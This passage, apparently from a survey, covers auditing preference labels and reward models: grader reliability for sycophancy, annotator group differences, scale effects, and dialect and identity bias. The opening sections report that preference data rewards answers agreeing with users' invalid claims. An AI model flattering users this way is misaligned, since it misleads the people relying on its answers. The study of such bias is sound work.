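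An experiment could separate the effect of the annotator's role from that of the prompts and answers by having people who hadn't written the prompts judge the same Arena pairs. If they didn't favour agreement with invalid moral claims, the users' stake in the answer would be the likely cause of the preference. If they did, the cause would more likely be the prompts or the answers.

### How good is the grader?

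All the gaps depend on a language model's judgements. To check them, three of the researchers labelled whether each of 299 answers was inappropriate agreement, and the model matched their majority label on 275 (92%). The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final labels, which probably made the majority clearer than independent labels would have.

Studies with independent labels report less agreement, although their tasks differed somewhat. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), people agreed with one another 75.2% of the time about whether an answer implied that the user had done something wrong, and GPT-4o matched the majority judgment on 81.5% of answers. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators classified 48 conversations as sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate, with 86.1% agreement.

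All 24 of the Meta grader's errors were flags on answers that the human majority considered acceptable. It flagged a seventh of those answers. If these false flags are equally common among preferred and rejected answers, they reduce the measured gap by a seventh, and HH-RLHF's 2.3 points should be about 2.7. But if the grader tends to flag warm language, and annotators like warmth for its own sake, the measured gap is too large.

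Other measures of sycophancy have this second problem. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of measures that includes emotional validation and indirect language, and found that preference datasets reward sycophancy by those measures. *FIGS* (2026) argues that ELEPHANT counts warmth itself as sycophancy. Replies written to minimize their ELEPHANT scores passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate test of whether they gave the user appropriate validation.

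The 92% may also overstate the grader's accuracy on the preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other language models regrade many of the Arena and HH-RLHF pairs. Any two graders gave the same verdict on inappropriate agreement for only 71–78% of answers, with kappas between 0.39 and 0.52. All three found a positive overall gap in every dataset, but the researchers recomputed only the overall gaps with the other two graders, so the 23.4 for invalid moral claims comes from a single grader.

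The validity labels are another source of doubt. A moral claim is harder to call invalid than the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, because the study's rules reserve "invalid" for factual errors and have a separate label for values. Each conversation takes the label of its worst claim, and conversations averaged at least two claims, so in some of the "invalid moral" conversations the invalid claim may have been a factual one. In others, Gemini presumably decided that the user had misjudged a person or a situation. If its standards differ from those of Arena's voters, part of the 23.4 points measures that disagreement. The researchers say that their method doesn't extend to questions of advice, taste or values that have no reference.

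### When a preference for agreement is a bias

The 59% for HH-RLHF does not by itself establish a bias, because much of it comes from annotators who chose an answer that rightly agreed with the user. The 58% for inappropriate agreement is a bias if developers use the labels as evidence of accuracy or good advice. If the labels are meant to record what users like to hear, the 58% is accurate, though the earlier experiments on personal conflicts are a reason not to train on that target.

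*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three families of open models were already about as sycophantic before preference training as after it, so a bias in the labels doesn't prove that the labels made a model sycophantic.

For an audit, several people should judge each claim in the prompt before they see the answers or the preference label. Otherwise, a persuasive answer could influence the reference as well as the label. The auditor can then calculate the result twice, first assuming that an answer may fairly agree with contested and unverifiable claims, and then assuming that it should qualify them. If the two results point in opposite directions, the auditor can't tell from the labels whether annotators are biased on those claims, and the developer has to decide how a good answer should treat them.

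If the bias appears only on clearly wrong claims, the developer should correct those pairs or collect more pairs with such claims. Penalizing agreement in general would also teach the model to contradict users who are right.

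## Differences between groups of annotators

Datasets such as HH-RLHF and Arena differ in their prompts and answers as well as their annotators. To find a difference between women and men, or between two countries, an auditor has to show the same pairs of answers to people from each group. Even then, one group may give higher scores to everything, or a few unusual people may account for the whole difference.

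### Enough people, judging the same pairs

Differences between groups of annotators are easier to interpret when every group rates the same material. DICES-350, a dataset of safety ratings, comes close to this. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses its ratings from 104 annotators, who each judged nearly all of the same 350 conversations between people and AI systems by answering yes, no or unsure. PRISM is much broader, with 1,500 people from 75 countries, but they rated their own conversations, so lower scores from one country could reflect stricter standards or harder questions.

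The number of people in each group usually matters more than the number of labels. Suppose an auditor compares how often two groups choose the answer with a list, and that within each group people's own rates vary around the average with a standard deviation of 15 points. These are the 95% margins of error on the difference between the groups, if both averages are near 50%:

| People per group | Labels per person | Labels per group | Margin of error (points) |
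|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 4.6 |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same 50 people barely helps, because the auditor is still generalising from only 50 people. An auditor who treated the 1,000 labels in the first row as independent would report a margin of 4.4 points instead of 7.2.

*Activating the Annotator* (2026) shows how much a *p*-value can depend on whether ratings or annotators are the unit of analysis. The researchers prompted some annotators to draw on their lived experience and compared their harm ratings with those of others, with 60 people in one condition and 44 in the other. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.12 with the prompting and 2.78 without it. The *p*-value was 0.00004 when the researchers treated each of the 1,040 ratings as a separate observation, and 0.029 when they used one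 average per person. They rightly treat the second figure as their main result.

When a study has very few annotators, a difference between systems can stop being significant once the analysis accounts for disagreement among the annotators. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the output of eight systems on 290 items. The differences between the systems were highly significant when tested against the random scatter in the ratings (*p* < 10<sup>−16</sup>), but no larger than expected by chance when tested against how much the annotators disagreed about the systems (*p* = 0.76).

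The auditor should also show some pairs to the same people twice to measure how often their preferences change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If two groups agreed with each other on 65% of such pairs, group membership might explain hardly any of their disagreement, because people disagreed with themselves almost as often. The 68% is a rough figure, since it comes from only ten people.

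### A model with groups, people and pairs

A multilevel model estimates these sources of variation together. Let *y* be 1 when person *j*, who belongs to group *g*, chooses the answer with more of some feature in pair *i*:

$$\ln\frac{P(y_{ij}=1)}{P(y_{ij}=0)} = \mu + \alpha_g + u_j + v_i + w_{gi} + q_{ij}$$

Here μ is the average leaning towards the feature across everyone. The model assumes that each of the other terms has an average of zero and estimates how widely it varies:

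| Term | What it represents | What a large variance means |
|---|---|---|
| α<sub>g</sub> | A group's average leaning | The groups have different general tastes |
| *u<sub>j</sub>* | A person's leaning relative to their group | People within a group differ widely |
| *v<sub>i</sub>* | The pull of a particular pair on everyone | Some pairs are much clearer than others |
| *w<sub>gi</sub>* | A group's extra leaning on one pair | The groups disagree about particular pairs, which an average could hide |
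| *q<sub>ij</sub>* | A person's own view of one pair | People have stable opinions that their general taste doesn't predict |

The last variance requires repeated items, because a single choice doesn't show whether the annotator has a firm opinion or chose at random. With only two or three groups, the auditor should estimate each α<sub>g</sub> directly, since a variance estimated from so few values is unreliable. The outcome *y* must also refer to a feature. If it recorded only whether the annotator chose the answer on the left, and the order was random, α<sub>g</sub> would measure only the group's tendency to choose the left answer.

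A large variance for *w<sub>gi</sub>* may mean that the groups have different values, or that they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a technique from psychological testing called differential item functioning. It checks whether people from different groups who have the same overall tendency answer particular items differently. The auditor usually still has to interview annotators to find out why their answers differ.

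Comparing the variances also shows how well group membership predicts an individual's preference. Suppose two groups are the same size, a typical member of the first chooses lists 60% of the time (a log-odds of 0.4), a typical member of the second chooses them 50% of the time, and *u<sub>j</sub>* has a standard deviation of 0.6. The difference between the groups then accounts for 10% of the variation in people's preference for lists. If the auditor picked one person at random from each group, the person from the second group would like lists more than the person from the first 32% of the time.

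### Higher scores or different choices

Suppose one group of annotators typically scores two answers 90 and 70, and another scores them 60 and 40. The first group looks more generous, but both groups prefer the first answer by 20 points, so they differ only in how they use the scale. If the second group had instead scored the answers 40 and 60, the groups would rank them differently. Only a difference in ranking can change a preference label, because an annotator's general generosity affects both scores and cancels out when they are compared.

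*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) found that listeners in Japan, Argentina and Italy differed both in how they used the rating scale and in which of several descriptors they thought fitted the music. The Japanese listeners gave higher ratings on average (2.69, compared with 1.98 and 1.97 for the other two groups) but used the ends of the scale about half as often. Standardising the ratings, by subtracting each person's average and dividing by that person's spread, removed the overall difference between the countries, but the differences over which descriptors fitted remained about as large.

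The first of these results was almost inevitable, because once every person has an average of zero, every country does too. This is true whether the original difference came from a habit of using high numbers or from Japanese listeners really hearing more in the music. The differences that remained are more informative, since standardising could have removed them.

Differences in how people use the rating scale can affect the data again when developers turn ratings into preference pairs. If developers keep only pairs whose scores are at least 20 points apart, people who spread their ratings widely will contribute more pairs than people who stay near the middle. A group that avoids extreme scores would then have less influence on the data, even if its members rank the responses the same way as everyone else.

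### A pool that does not match the population

A third problem arises when groups differ in ranking and the annotator pool contains them in the wrong proportions. In this invented example, group A makes up 80% of the pool and prefers answer X 60% of the time, while group B prefers it 30% of the time:

$$0.8 \times 0.60 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.54 \qquad\qquad 0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.45$$

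The pool favours X, but a target population split evenly between the groups would prefer the alternative. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a reward model trained on the pool's labels would score X 0.16 higher than the alternative, when it should score X 0.20 lower. This happens without any annotator making a mistake, because X wins whenever group A makes up more than two-thirds of the people asked.

An unrepresentative pool of annotators does not bias the labels on questions where the groups agree. If two groups each preferred response X 54% of the time, any mixture of them would also prefer it 54% of the time. To establish a bias, an auditor therefore needs the groups' answers to the same pairs as well as a table of annotators' ages and nationalities.

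### Reweighting and its limits

Reweighting weights each label by the annotator group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool. In the example, labels from group A get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and those from group B get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which brings the result to 45%. With 1,000 annotators giving one label each, the margin of error is 3.6 points, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the population would reject X.

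Suppose instead that the pool has only ten people from group B and 990 from group A. The weight for group B rises to 50. The estimate is still 45% on average, but its margin of error is about 14 points, and each of the ten people controls 5 points of the result. The effective number of labels, by a standard formula, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², is 40 out of 1,000, compared with 640 in the first pool. Collecting more labels from the same ten people would slightly reduce the error from their personal inconsistency, but not the error from sampling so few people.

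Reweighting also assumes that the members of a group who became annotators resemble those who didn't. If the ten are all university students who answer surveys for money, giving them a weight of 50 treats the preferences of such students as those of the whole group. The number of groups also grows quickly when characteristics are combined. In one of the studies discussed below, the categories for gender, race, age and education allow 360 combinations, but there were only 262 annotators.

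The usual remedy is to draw the estimates for small groups towards the overall average. The estimate keeps a fraction ω of the group's observed difference:

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

Here τ² is the variance between groups and *V* is the sampling variance of this group's estimate. If groups typically differ by 10 points and 200 members of group B prefer X 30% of the time, the adjusted estimate is 32%. If the 30% comes from ten people, the adjusted estimate is 46%, fairly close to the pool's 54%. The adjustment lowers the average error across many groups, but it makes a small group with unusual views look more like the majority than it is, and the only good solution is to recruit more people from that group.

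### What the group studies found

The most detailed evidence comes from tasks similar to preference labelling. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) describes POPQUORN, a dataset labelled by a sample of annotators that matched the US population in sex, age and race. In one task, 262 annotators each rated the offensiveness of about 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Pei and Jurgens used a regression to estimate how ratings differed between groups, controlling for the comment being rated.

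The regression has a term for each comment but none for each person. It corresponds to the multilevel model without *u<sub>j</sub>*, so the published standard errors are probably too small. The last column shows roughly what they would be if two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, which is an assumption:

| Group (compared with) | Difference in rating | Published standard error | Adjusted standard error |
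|---|---|---|---|
| Black (Asian) | +0.18 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| Hispanic or Latino (Asian) | −0.41 | 0.078 | 0.19 |
| White (Asian) | −0.10 | 0.038 | 0.09 |
| Aged 60–64 (18–25) | +0.31 | 0.050 | 0.12 |
| Women (men) | −0.02 | 0.020 | 0.05 |

With the published standard errors, every difference except the one for women is statistically significant. After the adjustment, only the differences for Hispanic annotators and annotators aged 60–64 are more than two standard errors from zero. The others may still be real, but the study has too few annotators to establish them.

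Black annotators rated the same comments as more offensive than other groups did, so Pei and Jurgens worry that classifiers trained on White annotators' labels underestimate offence. But in a separate task with different participants, Black annotators also rated the same emails as more polite than other groups did. A habit of choosing higher numbers could explain both results, but greater sensitivity to rudeness probably would not. Pairwise comparisons of the same comments would help show which explanation is right.

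Pei and Jurgens also report that White annotators' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the dataset's original offensiveness scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. They suggest that the original annotators were mostly White. However, each comment received fewer than nine ratings. In a sample that matches the US population, perhaps six would come from White annotators and one from a Black annotator, and an average of six ratings is much more reliable than a single rating. If we take the study's agreement figure of 0.29 as the reliability of one rating, having one rating instead of six would lower the correlation from 0.66 to about 0.42 even if the two groups had identical views.

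Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, avoided the scale problem by asking about pairs. They showed 1,000 annotators 20 pairs each, drawn from 1,500 pairs of often toxic comments that were alike except for the social group they mentioned. Annotators said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and not the other. They also guessed what the average American would answer. The table gives the odds of accepting different treatment, relative to the comparison group:

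| Group (compared with) | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over (younger) | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents (Democrats) | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans (Democrats) | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| High school education (bachelor's degree) | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| White (non-White) | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.91 |
| LGBTQ+ (others) | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.25 |

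These effects are modest. If 30% of people with a degree accepted different treatment, an odds ratio of 0.79 would mean that about 25% of those with a high school education did. The researchers chose the pairs that had divided earlier annotators most, so differences on ordinary pairs are probably smaller. They corrected the *p*-values for multiple tests, but if the regression treats each person's 20 answers as independent, those values are still too low.

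The differences between groups depended on whether the question asked annotators for their own view or for a prediction of other people's. Older annotators were less likely than younger ones to accept different treatment themselves, but more likely to think that the average American would. (The odds ratios imply these age results, although the study's text describes them the other way round.) An instruction that leaves people unsure which to give could therefore create or hide a difference between groups.

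There is less direct evidence from preference datasets. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimated how generously each of 1,394 PRISM annotators scored on the 0–100 scale and how widely they spread their scores. It then tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English predicted these habits. After correction for multiple tests, only the effect of gender on generosity remained, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation between people. These tests covered only how annotators used the scale, so the groups could still rank answers differently. It is still unknown whether the minority of Community Alignment annotators who prefer prose to lists share a country, an age or a political outlook.

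### Groups predict individuals poorly

Orlikowski and colleagues trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual ratings and tested how much demographics helped. They combined five datasets, including DICES-350 and POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings, which together contained about 147,000 ratings from 2,614 people. They added the annotator's age, gender, race and education to the text for some versions of the model, and an ID number unique to that person for others.

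When the model was trained on other ratings by the same annotators, demographics improved its predictions a little, and each annotator's identification number improved them much more. For annotators missing from the training data, demographics added almost nothing. Most of the earlier gain from demographics came from annotators with a unique combination of traits, which singled them out just as an identification number would. One might be the only Hispanic man aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, for example.

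This doesn't contradict the group averages from POPQUORN. Groups can differ on average while people within each group differ far more from one another, as in the example with lists, where group membership accounted for 10% of the variation. The study used one fairly small model and only four traits, so politics, religion or nationality might predict more. But the result is good evidence against replacing missing annotators with a language model told to answer as, for example, a Black woman in her sixties.

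Lerner and colleagues found something similar when they trained a classifier on each group's answers. A group's own classifier usually predicted its judgements no better than the other groups' classifiers did. But for combinations of groups, such as older women, an equally weighted average of the groups' classifiers predicted judgements better than a single classifier that weighted every label equally. The researchers suggest that averaging reduced the influence of the groups that supplied the most labels.

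Ghafouri and colleagues used a multilevel model to test whether demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural measures predicted which PluriHarms annotators would be inconsistent. The measures explained little or none of the variation in consistency, though the researchers can't rule out small effects. Developers therefore have no basis in these data for screening out a group as careless or dismissing its different labels as noise.

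### Correcting each person's scale

Since individuals vary so much, an auditor can correct for scale use person by person, without any demographic information. Raj's method, PEBS, compares each annotator's scores with the predictions of a shared reward model and fits a straight line:

$$\text{score} = a_j \times \text{predicted reward} + b_j + \text{error}$$

The offset *b<sub>j</sub>* is higher for generous annotators, and the slope *a<sub>j</sub>* is higher for those who spread their scores widely. Six ratings are too few to estimate either well, so PEBS pulls both towards the average with the same formula it uses for small groups. Suppose offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points across annotators, and one annotator's ratings have a standard deviation of 20. If an annotator's six ratings average 20 points above the overall mean, PEBS attributes 12 of those points to the annotator's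 offset. With 30 ratings, it attributes almost 18.

On PRISM, Raj measured how far the predictions missed ratings that he had held back:

| Method | Typical error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines drawn towards the average (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.6%, with a 95% interval of 7.6% to 9.4%. A similar test on PluriHarms showed a 9.7% reduction. Much of the gain comes from learning which annotators give high scores, and Raj found that some of it appeared even after he shuffled the predicted rewards to make them meaningless.

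The correction didn't change which answer the model expected people to choose, so its accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. In the formula, the offset cancels when the model compares one person's scores for two answers, and a positive slope can change the size of the difference but not reverse it. PEBS can therefore correct scores that a developer averages across people, but not disagreements about which answer is better.

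PEBS may also remove information the developer needs. Suppose a model gives worse answers in Swahili than in English, and Swahili speakers rate nearly everything 20 points lower as a result. If the shared reward model doesn't score the poorer answers lower, PEBS will attribute the low ratings to the annotators' rating habits and remove most of the gap. Before calibrating, the auditor should check whether annotators with low offsets saw the same answers as everyone else.

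### Differences created by the ends of a scale

Auditors often want to know whether a feature affects one group more than another, which statisticians call an interaction. A scale with a top and a bottom can produce one where none exists. Suppose group B considers all content two points more harmful than group A does, but the scale stops at 5:

| | Group A | Group B's view | Group B's recorded rating | Recorded gap |
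|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild content | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Severe content | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

An auditor would conclude that group B is especially sensitive to mild content, even though the groups differ by the same amount on all content. *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) examines this general problem, in which the distribution and scale of the outcome produce false interactions. Rounding to whole numbers adds to the problem. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which concerns audits of language models' answers, simulated data in which the underlying effects were additive, then rounded the data to a bounded scale. In 19 of 20 settings, a test that should have reported an interaction in 5% of datasets did so more often. The study points out that these interactions do exist in the rounded answers, so a better test won't remove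 them. But it is a mistake to interpret them as differences in what people think.

Preference shares can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the same influence changes a share by fewer percentage points when it is already near either limit. An influence that raises a 50% share to 73% would raise a 90% share only to 96%. The auditor should therefore test interactions on the log-odds scale and be suspicious of any that appear only in percentages.

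A simple check for ratings is to report how often each group used the highest and lowest scores. A Tobit regression treats a 5 on a five-point scale as "5 or more" and estimates what the difference between groups would be if the scale had no limits. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used this method in two experiments on attitudes. In the first, about 27% of people chose the top score for one item with or without the treatment, and the Tobit estimate matched the ordinary one. In the second, the treatment moved another 7 to 11% of people to the top score, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. The method assumes a particular bell-shaped distribution beyond the ends of the scale, which nobody can observe, so agreement between the two estimates is more reassuring than a precise correction.

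### Fatigue and distress

The same person may also judge differently on different days. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained stress can change what annotators reward, for example by making them favour immediate emotional validation. They call this a rater state shift. In their model, an answer's score can depend on the annotator's state, so the labels reflect an average over the states that were common during annotation.

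Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two possible sources of stress among annotators. The material in the preference task may be distressing, or people may move between preference labelling and safety work, in which they read violent or abusive content. However, most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less is known about people who compare ordinary answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis with five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but they haven't measured an effect on any preference dataset.

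Existing datasets are poorly suited to testing the idea because, although they often include timestamps, they rarely record workload, breaks or what the annotator read beforehand. A direct test would give the same people comparable pairs after a session of distressing material and after an ordinary session, in random order. Detecting a shift from 50% to 65% with 80% probability would take about 170 independent judgements in each condition, and smaller shifts would take many more.

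If distressing work changes how annotators label, it could distort comparisons between groups, because vendors may assign that work unevenly. For example, if a company sends most of its safety labelling to one country, the effects of the work could look like a national preference. Reweighting the country's labels would then not address the cause, but better working conditions might.

### Bias or a legitimate difference

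Whether a group difference is a fault depends on what the labels should record. POPQUORN also included reading questions whose answers appear in a passage. Annotators with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those with a high school education on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. These labels should record the correct answer, so a wrong answer is an error whoever gives it, and weighting the groups by population would preserve the errors. However, Pei and Jurgens examined 50 questions on which annotators had not fully matched the answer key and found 8 where the annotators were right and the key was wrong.

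Questions of offence, politics or taste have no such key, and removing a group's disagreement may remove the information the developer wanted. A developer can do this unintentionally. Suppose a developer drops annotators who agree with the majority on fewer than half of 20 test pairs, and every pair resembles the invented example, so that the majority chooses X. About 87% of group A would pass, but only 5% of group B. Group B's share of the pool would fall from 20% to about 1%. Agreement between the remaining annotators would rise, which the developer might take as a sign of better data.

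A reward model can also override a minority's preferences when the annotator pool is perfectly representative. If group B really is 20% of the population, 54% is the correct result for X, and a single reward model will score X higher for everyone, including group B, which rejects it 70% of the time. Under Coyne's authority model, this may be a fair outcome of a vote on a rule that has to apply to everyone. It is harder to justify for tone or length, where a developer could give different people different answers.

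Giving both groups equal weight isn't neutral either. If group B is a fifth of the population, each of its members then has four times the influence of a member of group A. That may be right when the question specifically concerns group B, such as whether a joke about its members is harmful, but it would be hard to defend when the question is how long a recipe should be.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether a dataset combines people's judgements at the level that matches the developer's claim about the resulting system. A developer who claims that a model reflects its users' views as a whole can report one weighted average. A developer who claims that it works well for each group needs to report a separate result for each, with a margin of error based on the number of people in that group. Both claims require the developer to keep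 every annotator's individual labels.

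## Bias against dialects and social groups in the answers judged

An auditor can test whether annotators mark an answer down for its dialect or for the social group it mentions by showing them two versions that differ only in that respect. These are counterfactual pairs, like those used for style. Dialect pairs are harder to write because a dialect has its own grammar and the auditor may not speak it.

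Most of the research concerns African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the US and Canada speak. Researchers also call it African American English or African American Vernacular English. They compare it with White Mainstream English, also known as Standard American English. Most of the studies test reward models rather than human labels, and a reward model's bias may not come from its labels.

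### Writing one answer in two dialects

The easiest way to make matched texts is to translate by rule. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, combined two published sets of rules that turn mainstream English into AAL. One set changes the grammar, so "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?". The other respells words to match their pronunciation. Three AAL speakers checked the grammar rules on more than 2,500 sentence pairs and found each rule at least 91.4% accurate. AAL-speaking linguistics students gave the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness. A judge who rejects such a text may therefore dislike the awkward writing rather than the dialect.

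The alternative is to start with AAL text and have AAL speakers rewrite it in mainstream English, as four did for *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023). This costs more, but the dialect version is authentic.

Speakers of the dialect should check the pairs in either case, and they should also rate some genuine texts so that the auditor knows what naturalness score to expect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black American annotators tended to disagree that a set of human-written tweets sounded like something a Black American would say, but agreed that language models' continuations did.

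Some questions also get more consistent answers than others. Annotators for *Data Caricatures* (2025) largely agreed on whether a text used African American Language (AAL) (a kappa of 0.75) and whether a native speaker wrote it (0.62). They agreed little on whether its use of AAL was appropriate (0.19), and no more than chance would predict on whether it reinforced a stereotype (−0.02). A few speakers can settle whether a text is AAL, but an auditor needs a larger panel to estimate how many people would consider it a caricature.

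Changing only the social group is easier, since the auditor can often do it by replacing one word. The main risk is that the swap also changes the right answer, as when "Christian" replaces "Muslim" in a question about fasting in Ramadan.

### The score gap and the accuracy gap

For a reward model, the auditor computes two quantities. Let *r* be the score, *x* the prompt, and *y*<sup>M</sup> and *y*<sup>D</sup> the mainstream and dialect versions of the same answer:

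$$\text{score gap} = \text{mean}\big[r(x, y^{M}) - r(x, y^{D})\big]$$

$$\text{accuracy gap} = \text{accuracy on mainstream pairs} - \text{accuracy on dialect pairs}$$

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model scores the better answer higher. If dialect makes no difference, the accuracy gap and the score gap are both zero. With human labels, the auditor replaces the score gap with the share of comparisons in which annotators prefer the mainstream version, which is 50% if there is no bias.

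Neither the accuracy gap nor the score gap can replace the other, because a reward model can have one without the other. Suppose a model subtracts 0.5 from the score of every AAL answer. When both answers in a pair are in AAL, the penalty cancels and the accuracy gap is zero. But an AAL answer that should score 0.3 higher than a mainstream one will score 0.2 lower. Another model might be worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones in AAL without favouring either dialect, which would produce an accuracy gap but no score gap.

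### Seventeen reward models

Mire and colleagues translated 1,843 examples from RewardBench, after removing programming questions because translation would have broken the code. They also used 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets, which have no prompts. They measured preference as Cohen's *d*, the average score gap divided by a standard deviation, where positive values favour mainstream English. The averages here come from the published figures for the 17 models:

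| Test | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when prompts and answers are in AAL | −4 points | −7 to −1 |
| Preference for mainstream English, rule-translated answers | 0.68 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Preference for mainstream English, human-written texts | −0.07 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Preference for a mainstream reply to an AAL prompt | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Preference for a mainstream reply to a mainstream prompt | 0.62 | 0.39 to 0.96 |

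Accuracy fell for every model, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favoured a refusal to a question about a partner's PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but favoured the answer "1234" when it was in African American Language (AAL). The calculation assumes that the better answer is still better after translation, which Mire and colleagues checked on only a limited number of examples.

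Unfamiliar spelling of any kind might also lower accuracy, so a good audit would include mainstream texts with typos as a control. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) used this control with language models solving reasoning problems. AAL lowered their accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with at most 1.2 for typos, odd capitalisation and translation into other languages. This makes it less likely that the accuracy gap in reward models is only a reaction to noise, but the result needs to be tested on reward models themselves.

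The evidence on preference is weaker than the second row of the table suggests. All 17 models preferred mainstream English on RewardBench, where rules had produced the AAL versions. On the human-written texts, six preferred mainstream English, nine preferred AAL, and two had no significant preference. Mire and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the tweets, which differ from the data that reward models usually score. The direction of rewriting could also matter, because the AAL version was the rewrite in RewardBench and the mainstream version was the rewrite in the human-written pairs. If rewriting makes a text worse, it exaggerates the preference for mainstream English in the first set and hides it in the second.

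The last two rows concern whether reward models steer conversations away from the user's dialect. A model that rewarded replies in the user's own dialect would prefer AAL replies when the prompt was in AAL, and none did. But the preference for mainstream replies was almost as strong after an AAL prompt as after a mainstream one, so the prompt's dialect barely mattered. These rows therefore mostly measure the general preference for mainstream English again, on the same rule-translated texts. They imply that a language model trained with these scores would tend to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English, although the researchers didn't train one to check this.

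### Gaps that change direction

Elle also tested ten reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and found no consistent penalty for AAL. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once with the problem in mainstream English and once with it in AAL. The average gap between the two scores was significantly different from zero for eight of the ten models, but its direction depended on the task. Averaged across models, the gap favoured mainstream English for algorithms (+0.43) and AAL for logic (−0.08) and planning (−0.14), with no significant gap for mathematics. These effects were small, with Cohen's *d* of at most 0.25.

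The two studies are compatible because Mire and colleagues varied the dialect of the answers, whereas Elle varied the dialect of the question. Since Bradley-Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt, a reward model could score every answer to the AAL version of a problem 0.4 lower without changing which answer it prefers. Elle's gaps may therefore partly reflect arbitrary offsets between prompts, which would help explain why the gaps change direction between tasks. The gaps don't rule out a consistent preference for answers in mainstream English.

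Elle also had the reward models score single words and word fragments as answers to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?". Those found only in the dialect texts scored 0.55 higher on average than those found only in the mainstream texts. However, they were not matched pairs, and the two lists differ in meaning and formality as well as dialect. The dialect list included "wanna" and "lil", while the mainstream list included "Calculate" and "regardless". The result is therefore weak evidence that reward models favor AAL, but it is a reason not to predict a model's score for a whole answer from its scores for individual words.

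### Changing only the stated identity

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested reward models for bias between social groups by adding a sentence such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of an answer. They used two measures. The win-rate deviation is the share of identical answers for which the model prefers one prefix to another, minus 0.5. The accuracy deviation is the change in the model's accuracy when the better and worse answers carry particular prefixes. An unbiased model would score zero on both.

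They trained a reward model based on Llama 2 7B on answers from Reddit's legal advice forum, using upvotes as labels. When the answers were identical, it preferred the "woman" version to the "man" version 90% of the time, and the "black" version to the "white" version 79% of the time. As in the style tests, a slight but constant advantage can produce such rates, so accuracy gives a better idea of the size:

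| Better answer begins | Worse answer begins | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No prefix | No prefix | 79.1% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 84.9% |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | 69.9% |

Using the same equations as for style and verified correctness, the prefix contributes 0.44 to the log-odds and the difference in quality contributes 1.28. The prefix, a single irrelevant sentence, therefore had about a third as much effect on the log-odds as the difference in quality between the two answers.

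The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on four Reddit forums consistently favoured the "woman" prefix and usually favoured "black" over "white". Models trained on HH-RLHF tended to favour "white" over "black", but they preferred answers with no prefix, perhaps because the machine-written answers in that dataset don't normally include a statement of the writer's gender or race.

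Kumar and colleagues trace the bias mainly to the datasets. The base models had different leanings before training on the Reddit data but similar ones afterwards. This doesn't show that Reddit voters prefer women's answers, because comments that mention the writer's identity may win votes for other reasons, such as describing first-hand experience, and the models could generalise from those comments. The researchers didn't check how often such comments won in the original data.

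The remedy was to add three copies of each training pair with random prefixes and the original label. This greatly reduced the accuracy deviation with little loss of ordinary accuracy, and training on gender prefixes also reduced the deviation for race. The method assumes that the prefix should never affect a preference. That is sensible for legal advice, but a reader who asks what pregnancy feels like may reasonably care who is answering.

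### Whose opinions do reward models match?

A reward model can also favour a group's opinions without any mention of the group. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score every option in multiple-choice opinion questions, then converted the scores into shares:

$$P(\text{option}) = \frac{e^{r(\text{option})}}{\sum_{c} e^{r(c)}}$$

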